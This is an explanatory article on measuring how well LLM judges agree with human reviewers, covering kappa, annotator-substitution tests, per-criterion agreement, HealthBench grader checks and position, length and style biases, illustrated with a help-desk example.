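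A high correlation can also come entirely from an easy distinction. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested judges on whether two database entries describe the same thing. Claude Opus 4.7 had an overall correlation of 0.92 with the human consensus and a kappa of 0.87. But when the prompt revealed which pairs were matches, the correlation between judges and people was only 0.23 to 0.41 within the matching pairs, compared with 0.78 to 0.87 within the non-matching ones. Matching pairs probably had similar scores, which lowers any correlation. Even so, the 0.92 is little guide to how well the judge would rank good matches against each other.

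Whichever measure the company picks, it needs a confidence interval. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (2025) describes an industrial project with as few as 25 labelled samples per model. If a judge agrees with people on 22 of 25 items, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between 70% and 96%. If it agrees on 264 of 300, the range narrows to between 84% and 91%. The bootstrap, a popular way to get an interval, redraws the sample many times and measures how much the result varies. In Arawjo's simulations, bootstrap intervals were often unreliable with fewer than 100 items.

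### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

The largest comparison of judges so far shows how much the choice of measure and dataset can matter. Norman and colleagues ran 21 models from nine providers on three benchmarks in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgements. The benchmarks were MT-Bench, RewardBench (2,981 pairs of responses) and JudgeBench (350 items where one answer is objectively correct).

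On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points above kappa for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with a raw agreement of 85%. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it, because their raw figure leaves out items that people called a tie, while their kappa appears to include them. Zheng and colleagues' results for GPT-4 suggest how much this matters. GPT-4's agreement with people was 85% without ties and 66% with them. With ties included, random verdicts would match 33% of the votes, so correcting the 66% for chance gives (0.66 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.49. Of the 36 points between 85% and 0.49, about 19 come from leaving out ties and about 17 from chance.

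Norman and colleagues are also wrong that balanced labels raise chance agreement. Balanced labels lower it, as the example with 95% passes shows. Their practical advice still holds despite both problems. Anyone who reads "85% agreement" should find out which items the figure leaves out and what a random judge would have scored.

The ranking of judges also changed from one benchmark to another. Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on MT-Bench but near the bottom on JudgeBench, where the published kappas put it 20th. That 15-place drop matches the largest shift given in the paper's results section, although the abstract gives it as 14. Based on the same kappas, only Gemini 3.1 Pro is in the top three on all three benchmarks.

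Some of this movement is noise, because the MT-Bench kappas are so close together (0.38 to 0.51) that a tiny difference can move a judge several places. JudgeBench separates the models much better, with kappas from 0.27 to 0.88. Over two years of releases, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, kappa barely changed on MT-Bench (0.45, 0.45 and 0.46) but rose on JudgeBench (0.31, 0.49 and 0.61). The researchers switched off or limited the newer models' step-by-step reasoning to keep the comparison even, so these models might have scored higher with full reasoning.

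From these results Norman and colleagues derive a minimum protocol for validating a judge:

1. Report kappa or alpha next to raw agreement, and treat it as the main figure.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders, and report how far the judge favours one position.
3. Repeat the evaluation at least three times, at temperature 0 (the setting with the least randomness) and with stored answers switched off.
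4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If the judge repeats itself almost perfectly (above 0.95), check that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable, because two of the judges failed exactly this check.

For the help desk, the first and third steps apply unchanged. The second and fifth matter only for judges that compare pairs, but the company grades one conversation at a time. The fourth helps the company choose which models to try, but the protocol doesn't require a judge to grade any help-desk conversations.

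### How well a person would do in the judge's place

Researchers often call a kappa above 0.6 "substantial" and one above 0.8 "almost perfect", but these labels are conventions that don't account for how hard the task is. Agreement between people is a better benchmark than a fixed threshold. If two careful reviewers reach a kappa of only 0.5 with each other on "shows understanding of the customer", an evaluator that reaches 0.5 with them is doing about as well as anyone could expect.

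In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people and an LLM judge scored the same work. The judge's correlation with the people's average score was 0.58 for image generation but only 0.17 for outreach messages and 0.16 for inventing acronyms. The paper treats agreement between people as a practical ceiling for the judge, but a judge can agree with the average more than the people agree with each other, because an average of several people's scores is less noisy than any one person's.

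Suppose three reviewers are each right about 80% of conversations, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them will agree on 68%. The majority of the three is right about 90% of the time, so a judge that is also right on 80% will agree with the majority on 74%. The judge's agreement rate is six points higher than the reviewers' agreement with each other, even though the judge is only as accurate as each reviewer.

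He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, remove this advantage by scoring people in the same way. They hold out each person in turn and measure how well that person agrees with the median of the others. They used three sets of human ratings from software engineering, covering 1,163 summaries of code, 400 commit messages (short notes that explain a change to a program) and 124 code snippets rated for readability. The best LLM judge from each original study did worse overall than the held-out people. Those judges (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4 and Mistral Large) are old, but the newer Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement.

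The overall figures also didn't show how much people disagreed with each other. When six raters scored how well each commit message described the change, they all gave the same score to only 8.5% of messages. On nearly half, the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

Some LLM judges seemed to beat people on the most disputed items. A study by He and colleagues shows that this can happen even if the judge has no skill. When researchers select items because a panel disagreed about them, the panel's agreement on those items is bound to be low, while the judge's scores played no part in the selection. The researchers tested this on disputed code summaries by putting a held-out person in the judge's role. That person showed the same apparent advantage that GPT-4 Turbo had in rating how completely a summary covered the code. The company should be suspicious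 of any claim that its judge does better than people on hard cases if those cases were chosen because the same people disagreed about them.

Measuring agreement between two models can't replace measuring agreement with people. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people and models labelled 90 items from a pilot study in astronomy. Two frontier models from different vendors reached a kappa of 0.60 with each other, while people reached 0.17. The judge agreed with the expert about as well as another person did, but human agreement was so low that matching it is almost no evidence that the judge is reliable. In such a case, it makes sense to fix the labelling task before testing any judge.

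### The alternative annotator test

A held-out comparison still leaves the company to decide how close is close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn it into a yes-or-no decision about whether a judge may take a person's place. They recommend at least three people who all label the same random sample of 50 to 100 items. The batch of 50 conversations that all three help-desk reviewers read is just large enough. The test then goes as follows:

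1. **Leave one person out.** For each conversation, calculate what share of the remaining reviewers gave the same label as the judge, and what share gave the same label as the person left out.
2. **Compare the two.** Count how often the judge did at least as well as the person, and how often the person did at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. **Apply the cost margin.** People cost far more than a judge, so subtract a margin from the person's figure. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
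4. **Test the difference.** The judge wins against this person if its figure is significantly higher than the person's reduced figure.
5. **Repeat for everyone and count the wins.** After a correction for running several tests at once, the judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

A judge can win even if it is somewhat worse than the reviewer, and the margin sets how much worse it can be. Suppose that on 100 conversations the judge and one reviewer tie 84 times, the judge is closer to the other reviewers 6 times, and the reviewer is closer 10 times. The judge's figure is 0.90 and the reviewer's is 0.94. A margin of 0.15 lowers the reviewer's figure to 0.79, and the judge wins (p is about 0.004). With a margin of 0.10, p is about 0.07 and the judge loses. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, almost every judge passed with margins above 0.3 and almost every judge failed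 with margins below 0.05. The company should therefore write down its margin before it looks at the results.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed with some prompt on every dataset except MT-Bench. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o with the basic prompt matched the majority on 68% of items and didn't win against any of the three people. The result is weaker than it looks because most items had labels from only two people, leaving just one to compare against. The models are also old now.

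Lopsided labels are a problem for this test too. On SummEval's "consistency" criterion, 89% of summaries received the top score from a majority of experts. A judge that always gave the top score would tie with people nearly every time and pass. Something similar happened in the experiments, where a small Mistral model passed on consistency although its correlation with the experts was only 0.10.

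The remedy is to weight each item by how rare its majority label is, so that all the failures together count as much as all the passes. However, weighting reduces the effective sample size. If 5 of 100 conversations are failures, each failure counts 19 times as much as a pass, and by Calderon and colleagues' formula the weighted sample is equivalent to only about 19 unweighted conversations. They recommend at least 30 for the standard version of the test.

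They also adapt the test for a single expert, which suits the help desk's search for dangerous advice. The product-safety engineer labels a sample, as do the support staff who would otherwise do the judge's work. The test then checks whether the judge matches the engineer at least as well as the staff do.

### When different people label different items

The alternative annotator test needs the same people to label every item. Many datasets don't meet this requirement, because crowdworkers often label a few items and leave, and some datasets don't record who gave which label. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026), which shares several authors with the original paper, removes the requirement. It needs at least three human labels per item, but they can come from anyone.

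AltRA-Test measures how a panel's agreement changes when the judge replaces one of its members. It draws a random set of items, with repeats allowed, and picks three human labels for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for these labels, swaps one label per item for the judge's, and calculates alpha again. It repeats this several hundred times.

The margin depends on how much people disagree. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. If the human panel's alpha is 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by 0.04, to 0.56. The judge passes if the panel stays within the margin in at least 95% of the repetitions, or nearly so. (Formally, the fifth percentile of the change in alpha plus the margin has to be above zero.)

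Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. When the models reasoned step by step, they passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairs (35%). When each judge used whichever of up to five prompting methods worked best, the total rose to 95 (47%), but this figure is optimistic because the prompt was chosen after seeing the results. Newer models did better but still failed on several datasets. With its best prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17.

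The choice of dataset affected the results more than the choice of judge. Every judge passed when judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed when judging persuasiveness. On a dataset about loneliness, people agreed with each other almost perfectly (0.90), but swapping in even the best judge cut the panel's agreement to 0.61.

There is some evidence that the test picks out accurate judges. CIFAR-10H is an image dataset with known correct answers, and people get 94% of them right on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. In simulations with 100 items, the test accepted 88% of the judges that were better than people and under 5% of those that were worse. However, the simulated labels follow simple rules, and naming what is in a picture is very different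 from deciding whether an assistant showed understanding.

A pass means little when people hardly agree with each other, because there is little agreement for the judge to reduce. In the simulations, even a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. A judge can also pass overall but agree poorly with some groups of people. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against the whole pool of annotators. When the researchers tested 13 demographic groups separately, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all 13, and the other three models failed among Latinx annotators.

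Both annotator tests measure whether a judge is an acceptable substitute for one reviewer on a panel, but the company wants it to grade 99,700 conversations without a panel. Different reviewers' mistakes partly cancel out over that many conversations, while a single judge may repeat the same mistake in every conversation of a certain kind. Its raw pass rate can therefore still be inaccurate even if it passes both tests. The tests also can't detect mistakes that the judge shares with the reviewers. If they all overlook the same exception in the refund policy, their agreement will be excellent.

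## Why agreement must be checked for each criterion

The help-desk judge grades three criteria, and it can agree closely with people on one and hardly at all on another. A single agreement figure for all its verdicts would hide this. Research on empathy, which is close to the company's criterion "shows understanding of the customer", provides some of the best evidence of how large the differences can be.

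*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) uses 200 conversations, 50 from each of four datasets, in which one person describes a personal problem and another responds. Each dataset has its own framework, a set of questions about the responder, and the four frameworks contain 21 questions in all. Some concern things a reader can point to, such as practical advice, while others concern how a reply would make the other person feel. Three communication experts, all co-authors of the paper, gave 1,050 ratings each, and crowdworkers gave another 2,844. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the same conversations and performed similarly, so the detailed results are for Gemini only.

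The ratings use scales of three to seven points, so the researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which counts each disagreement by the square of its size. A 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5. Gemini's weighted kappa with the experts' median rating had a median of 0.60 across the 21 questions, but it ran from 0.17 to 0.86. Eight of the questions show the pattern:

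| What the rater had to judge | Pairs of experts | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged the person to say more | 0.62 to 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Explored the person's experiences and feelings | 0.74 to 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Gave practical advice | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Paraphrased to show understanding | 0.37 to 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Communicated an understanding | 0.26 to 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
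| Would make the person feel understood | 0.51 to 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Wrote fluently | 0.11 to 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Dismissed the person's emotions | 0.35 to 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Someone who saw only the median of 0.60 would not know that this judge is poor at noticing when a responder dismisses somebody's emotions. At a help desk, dismissing a person's emotions may be the most important failure to catch.

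Gemini tended to agree more with the experts on questions where the experts agreed more with each other. Across the 21 questions, the correlation between expert–expert and expert–Gemini kappas was 0.67 (recalculating it from the published table gives nearer 0.6). For the crowd, the correlation was 0.17. A company can therefore roughly predict how well an LLM judge will do on a criterion by first having a few people grade it and checking how well they agree. The prediction is rough because a correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, and each kappa is based on just 50 conversations. The comparison also slightly favours Gemini, because it was compared with the median of three experts, while each expert was compared with a single colleague.

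### Why visible behaviour is easier to grade

Kumar and colleagues think that the experts agreed most on criteria they could check directly against the text. Two raters checking for practical advice can look for the same sentence, but raters judging whether someone understood have to infer an intention or feeling that isn't in the transcript, and each may use a different standard. One responder wrote that "we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats a personal problem as something everybody has. Only one of four crowdworkers agreed. Of the other three, one thought it validated the person's emotions, one that it encouraged them to say more, and one that it demonstrated understanding.

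Raters can also agree about an inferred quality because they share the same assumptions about it. In one dataset, the people who had described their problems also rated how the replies made them feel. On six of the nine questions, the crowd matched these ratings better than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. The researchers suspect this is simply because both the crowd and the recipients rated generously. Even so, the experts agreed fairly well with each other about how a reply would feel to the recipient, but hardly at all with the recipient.

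The table contains exceptions to the explanation. Paraphrasing is visible, yet the experts agreed less on it than on whether a reply would make someone feel understood. This may be because the datasets differ in conversation length and rating scale, so other evidence is worth looking at.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six models to grade a chatbot's answers on six yes/no criteria. There were 56 answers to requests about violence, crime and similar subjects, and 300 to requests for regulated advice (such as financial advice) or for decisions about people, such as whom to hire. The study has no human labels, so its figures show only whether the judges agreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha for the English answers was:

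| Criterion | Violence and crime | Regulated advice and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Is helpful | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Is safe | 0.60 | −0.04 |
| Explains its decision | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Gives warnings | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Is culturally sensitive | 0.03 | 0.19 |

On requests about violence and crime, judges agreed most about refusal, which is easy to see, and least about cultural sensitivity, which is mostly a matter of interpretation, as the explanation predicts. Refusal stayed at the top and cultural sensitivity at the bottom when the answers were translated into five other languages. But agreement about safety depended on the kind of request, with an alpha of 0.60 for violence and crime and roughly zero for regulated advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the regulated advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't be giving it, while other judges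 called most of it safe. A company that has validated a judge's "safety" verdicts on violent requests therefore knows very little about the judge's verdicts on financial ones.

The explanation does not easily account for warnings, because a warning is just as visible as a refusal. Part of the reason is that most of the labels were the same, which lowers alpha even though the judges' raw agreement was 82%. The researchers also read a sample of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts and found that it often overlooked missing warnings, which leave no sentence to point at, but was better at noticing appropriate content that was present. The help-desk judge may likewise catch a false statement about refunds more easily than a missing exception.

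At first sight, the clearest confirmation comes from law. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 assess freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three LLM judges then checked whether each assessment included the four steps in the Court's usual reasoning, and rated how comprehensive each step was on a five-point scale. The LLM judges matched the students on 96% to 98% of verdicts about whether a step was present, but their ratings of comprehensiveness had correlations of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average.

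Agreement about the steps is weak evidence that the judge can assess them, because the steps were nearly always present and a judge that answered "yes" every time would have matched the students on about 98% of verdicts. The correlation of 0.33 for comprehensiveness is respectable given how little the students agreed with each other (an alpha of 0.09). If a single student's ratings are that unreliable, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a judge that knew the true quality would be expected to correlate with that average at only about 0.48 (the square root of 0.23).

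The three judges agreed with each other much more than the students did, at 0.41, and Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges share a pattern that differs from the human one. That may be right, but the students' ratings are too noisy to establish it. Their scores clustered at 4 and 5, which by itself lowers alpha. The students were within one point of each other 87% of the time, and all three ranked the researchers' three prompts in the same order. Their ratings would have been a better standard for comparing prompts than for scoring individual answers.

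*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies a method from exam statistics to LLM judges. Item response theory assumes that each score depends on both the text's underlying quality and the way a particular judge hands out scores, and estimates the two separately. The researchers gave seven models the same criteria in four versions of the prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. They then estimated what share of the variation in the quality estimates reflected real differences between texts. By convention, this share should be at least 0.7.

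On a set of casual chats, reliability across the seven models was 0.70 to 0.73 for "groundedness" (whether a reply rests on the facts supplied), but only 0.34 to 0.53 for "understandability". Both criteria were yes/no, so the scale can't explain the gap. The gap fits the idea that visible qualities are easier to grade, although a shortage of incomprehensible replies could also produce it. No model was acceptable on every criterion when its scores also had to be stable across prompts. These figures involve no human ratings, so they measure reliability, not validity. On image tasks, the models' reliability was 0.80 or more, but their scores had almost no correlation with people's.

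SummEval's fluency ratings are the strongest counterexample. Bad grammar is easy to see, and when Haldar and colleagues compared each expert with the median of the other two, the average alpha was 0.57. Yet their two LLM judges agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. The experts gave 86% of the summaries a 5 for fluency, and Gemma 3 gave the same score as the experts on only 13% of summaries. The judges could partly tell better sentences from worse ones, with rank correlations of 0.25 for Gemma 3 and 0.30 for Qwen 3.5, but they marked nearly everything down, possibly because they penalized missing capital letters and the experts did not.

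So the company can guess that agreement will be lowest on "shows understanding of the customer", and will often be right, but it still has to measure it for all three criteria.

### How HealthBench checked its grader

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, is probably the largest published check of a judge against experts. Physicians wrote the criteria, and GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each one. To test this grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 "met" or "not met" verdicts from physicians on 34 criteria that many conversations share. Raw agreement is a poor measure here because about 77% of the verdicts were "met", so a grader that always chose "met" would agree with the physicians about 77% of the time. OpenAI instead used macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" so that the rarer label counts equally. Each label's F1 score combines the share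 of the grader's uses of that label that are correct with the share of the label's true cases that the grader identifies.

GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) independently repeated the test on 3,000 of the cases and got 0.707. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj et al., 2026) used a different grader, Gemma 4 31B, which scored 0.698. Physicians scored 0.672 when each was compared with the others on the same measure. Overall, the graders agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other.

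Physicians agree more on some HealthBench themes than on others. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that they split on 30% of cases in the "context seeking" theme, which tests whether a model notices that important details are missing and asks for them (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). They split on 26% of cases about emergency referrals and 19% of cases about expressing uncertainty. A grader that disagreed with physicians on a quarter of all cases could therefore be doing well on context seeking and badly on expressing uncertainty.

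Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the source of the disagreement, and their findings show that checking agreement by criterion has limits. The criterion explained about 16% of the variation in whether an answer passed, but only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed about it. Which physician gave the verdict explained even less. Criteria that called for a value judgement produced more disagreement than factual ones, as the idea about visible behaviour predicts, but the effect was tiny. Most of the disagreement was specific to particular cases, especially answers that were neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

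HealthBench's 34 shared criteria are all yes/no and all came from physicians, so they probably vary less than the help desk's three. Besides calculating a kappa for each criterion, the company should read the conversations on which its reviewers disagreed with each other or with the judge, because a criterion with a good kappa can still include a type of case that nobody grades consistently.

### Three causes of low agreement

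Before looking for a cause, the company should check whether nearly all the labels are the same, because that alone can make kappa low. The remedy is then to label a sample with more failures in it. If the labels are reasonably mixed, a low kappa usually has one of three causes:

| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion is unclear | People disagree with each other, and their reasons show that they are applying different rules | Rewrite the criterion or split it, then label a fresh batch |
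| The judge can't see or assess the evidence | People agree with each other, but the judge disagrees with them | Supply the evidence, and if that fails, change the judge |
| People hold different views | People still disagree when the rule is clear and they have all the evidence | Report the spread, or leave the criterion to people |

An unclear criterion also shows up in the judge's explanations. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes took "cultural sensitivity" to mean any reference to the user's culture and sometimes the absence of stereotypes. For the help desk, "shows understanding of the customer" could be split into "restates the problem correctly", "asks for nothing the customer has already provided" and "doesn't brush the complaint aside".

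Splitting a judgement into criteria only helps if people can grade each criterion separately. In one of the frameworks that Kumar and colleagues tested, raters answered nine questions about a reply, including how far it would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. For eight of the nine, the answers to the other questions predicted over 90% of the variation in an expert's ratings. Asking nine questions like these takes nine times as many ratings as asking one and adds very little information.

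Rewriting can also make a judge more consistent without making it much more accurate. When Choi and colleagues gave their judges more detailed instructions, the scores generally varied less between versions of the prompt, but the judges became only slightly better at separating good replies from bad ones. The company therefore needs new human labels after a rewrite to check whether its reviewers now agree with each other and whether the judge agrees with them.

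If the reviewers agree with each other but the judge disagrees with them, the company should first try giving the judge whatever the reviewers had, such as the customer's order history. If the judge still fails, it may be unable to assess that evidence. In *MeditronFO*, a clinician reviewed 60 items of medical training data and rejected 10. LLM judges found only three of the six factual errors and one of the four hallucinations. A stronger model might have done better, and so might the same judges with a medical reference, so it makes sense to change one thing at a time. The company should also compare the judge's prompt with the reviewers' instructions line by line, since a stray formatting rule can cause errors that look like a lack of ability.

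HealthBench offers a clue for telling missing evidence from real differences of opinion. Physicians on a separate panel had labelled some of the conversations as lacking context or being ambiguously phrased, and others as medically uncertain even with full information. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the first kind had about 2.5 times the odds of disagreement of conversations with no uncertainty. The second kind made no difference. So when reviewers disagree, they may lack information too, and the company should find out whether they'd still disagree after seeing the order history. (These labels accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so plenty of it has some other source.)

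A judge can agree poorly with human reviewers both because the reviewers disagree with each other and because the judge does worse than they do. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had Gemma 4 31B compare pairs of medical answers on five criteria and checked its judgements against clinicians'. The clinicians' kappa with each other was 0.31 on safety, against 0.40 to 0.62 on the other four criteria. The judge's kappa on safety was lower still, at 0.20, when measured against every clinician's review. Its kappa was also reported as 0.31, but that figure appears to cover only pairs on which the clinicians had agreed about safety, so it isn't comparable with the clinicians' own 0.31. Supplying evidence or changing the judge might bring it up to the clinicians' level, but can't resolve the disagreement among the clinicians.

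When reviewers hold different views, training everyone to follow the majority vote will raise kappa, but it hides the disagreement, which is what the company most needs to know about. It is better to report how many conversations each reviewer would pass, for example 55% for one and 75% for another. If both figures lead to the same decision, the disagreement doesn't matter. Otherwise, someone at the company has to decide which standard it wants.

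### What an average hides

Suppose the company tries a second judge. On a fresh sample, its kappa is 0.85 for "states the policy correctly", 0.68 for "answers the question" and 0.25 for "shows understanding of the customer". The average is 0.59, just short of what researchers often call "substantial", and on its own it would not reveal the low agreement on the third criterion.

The company then uses this judge to compare its old assistant with a new one, and adds up the results in a total score:

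| Criterion | Judge's kappa | Old assistant passes | New assistant passes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the policy correctly | 0.85 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Answers the question | 0.68 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Shows understanding of the customer | 0.25 | 60% | 75% | +15 |
| Average | 0.59 | 70% | 75% | +5 |

The new assistant scores five points higher overall, but the gain may not be real, because all of it comes from the criterion that the judge grades worst. Suppose 60% of each assistant's conversations truly show understanding. With the old assistant, the judge passes 70% of those and fails 55% of the rest. Its wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out, so the pass rate on this criterion is 60%. The new assistant apologises more often, and the judge is biased towards apologies. The judge now passes 85% of the conversations that show understanding and fails only 40% of the rest, so the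 pass rate rises to 75%. Repeating the agreement check on the new assistant would not reveal the problem, because kappa would be 0.27, slightly higher than before.

The error in a total score is the sum of each criterion's error multiplied by its weight. With three equally weighted criteria, a 15-point error in the understanding score adds five points of error to the total. If the company thinks understanding matters most and gives it half the weight, that grows to 7.5 points. Cutting its weight to a tenth would shrink the error to 1.5 points, but this is a poor way to correct a bad measurement, because weights should reflect what the company cares about and the total would then hardly reflect understanding.

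Adding more criteria doesn't reliably reduce the error in a total score either, because a judge may make the same mistake on several of them. Haldar and colleagues found an alpha of 0.53 between Gemma 3's scores for coherence and fluency, compared with −0.17 between the experts' scores, so adding Gemma's two scores together would partly count the same impression twice.

A stricter rule counts a conversation as good only if it passes all three criteria, which gives the criterion the judge is worst at even more influence. Suppose the judge correctly passes 95% of the conversations that deserve to pass the first criterion, 90% for the second and 70% for the third. If its errors are independent, it will pass only about 60% of the conversations that deserve to pass all three.

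Real totals can also depend heavily on one component. In *MeditronFO*, further training on medical data raised the HealthBench score of an open model, Apertus 70B, from 39.4% to 49.3%. On Apertus 70B and three of the other five models, scores for completeness rose by roughly 19 to 32 points, while scores for accuracy rose by 4 to 7. Communication quality fell on four of the six models. The new answers were also much longer. After adjusting for length, Apertus 70B's gain shrank from 10.0 points to 4.6, and EuroLLM 22B's gain of 3.5 points became a loss of 3.3. Completeness is a real merit in a medical answer, but a ten-point gain that comes largely from more complete and much longer answers doesn't show that a model is ten points better at medicine.

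The same researchers showed why subtracting a constant can't always correct a judge's error in a total score. They used Gemma 4 31B to grade answers from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and compared the scores with those OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1. Gemma's score was 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark but 6.4 points lower on the part that uses only the shared criteria. Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a single conversation and stricter on the shared ones, so the size and direction of the difference depended on the mix of criteria.

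The company should therefore publish the three pass rates separately, each with its own kappa and error rates. If managers want one number, the company can calculate the total with and without "shows understanding of the customer". If the new assistant wins only when that criterion is included, human reviewers should next check that criterion in conversations from both assistants, before the company replaces the old one.

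## Testing for errors that agreement figures hide

A judge can agree with people on most conversations and still favour something irrelevant, such as bulleted lists. This does most damage when the company compares two assistants and only one of them uses lists a lot. Suppose 70% of each assistant's conversations truly answer the question, and the judge is more lenient towards replies that contain a list:

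| Reply | Good conversations the judge passes | Bad conversations the judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| With a list | 95% | 50% |
| Without a list | 90% | 20% |

If the old assistant uses lists in 20% of its conversations and the new one in 80%, the judge's pass rates will be 71.5% and 79%, although the assistants are equally good. The judge's agreement with people would hardly reveal this error, since it would be 86% for the old assistant and 83% for the new one. If both assistants used lists in 20% of conversations, both would score 71.5%, which would correctly show them as equal.

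On some benchmarks, a judge's irrelevant preferences can raise its agreement figure. Chen and colleagues fitted simple predictors that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation. The predictors matched 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench and 62.4% of the labels in RewardBench, where guessing would get 50%. In RewardBench, choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time.

The company therefore has to test for each bias directly, by changing one irrelevant feature and checking whether the verdict changes too.

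### Position, length and style

Showing a judge each pair of answers in both orders tests for position bias. A judge with no position preference will choose the first answer 50% of the time across the two orders. Norman and colleagues measured how far 21 judges departed from 50% on MT-Bench. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which favoured one position about 69% of the time. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of 0.125.

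Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash also repeated their verdicts almost perfectly, with reliabilities of 0.992 and 0.988. Repeating a test can't reveal this kind of bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent whatever the answers said.

Judging each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, can show whether a judge is biased by order or only inconsistent. If a judge prefers one answer with probability p regardless of order, its two verdicts will conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Judges Matters* that Gemma 2 reversed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs, so the order must have influenced it. Across their four judges, all older open models, the rate was 55.4%.

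*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured bias using pairs of answers that should be judged a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts that favour a feature minus the share that go against it, so it runs from −1 to 1. In the test for position bias, the two answers in each pair were identical, and all five judges scored 0.04 or less.

That seems to contradict the 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five, but the measures differ in two ways. Norman and colleagues' measure can't exceed 0.5, so 0.125 would be 0.25 on Soumik's scale if there were no ties. More importantly, a judge can call a tie when two answers are identical, even if their order would affect its choice between different answers. When Soumik ran Gemini 2.5 Flash in both orders on MT-Bench and counted conflicting verdicts as ties, its agreement with people rose by 4.7 points, which suggests order affected its verdicts.

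However, judging answers in both orders can turn correct verdicts into ties. On LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is clearly better but the other looks appealing, this lowered all five judges' agreement by 1.5 to 11 points.

To test for length bias, Soumik paired 50 answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that were meant to add no new facts. As a check, Soumik also paired 25 complete answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length, and the judges correctly chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. Norman and colleagues instead calculated the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length for ordinary MT-Bench answers. To test for style bias, Soumik compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text.

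Five judges appear in both studies:

| Judge | Position: distance from half | Length: correlation on ordinary answers | Length: score with padded answers | Style: score for markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 0.003 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.001 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | 0.004 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.001 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
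| GPT-4o | 0.045 | 0.003 | −0.04 | +0.10 |

The two length columns suggest very different amounts of length bias in the same models. The padded pairs are a better test of whether length itself sways the judge, and three of the five judges clearly preferred padding. A correlation on ordinary answers mixes length with quality. If the better answers tend to be longer, a fair judge will show a positive correlation, and a judge that dislikes length may show none. Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges and concluded that length bias had become much smaller, but warned that they had used only one prompt and one measure.

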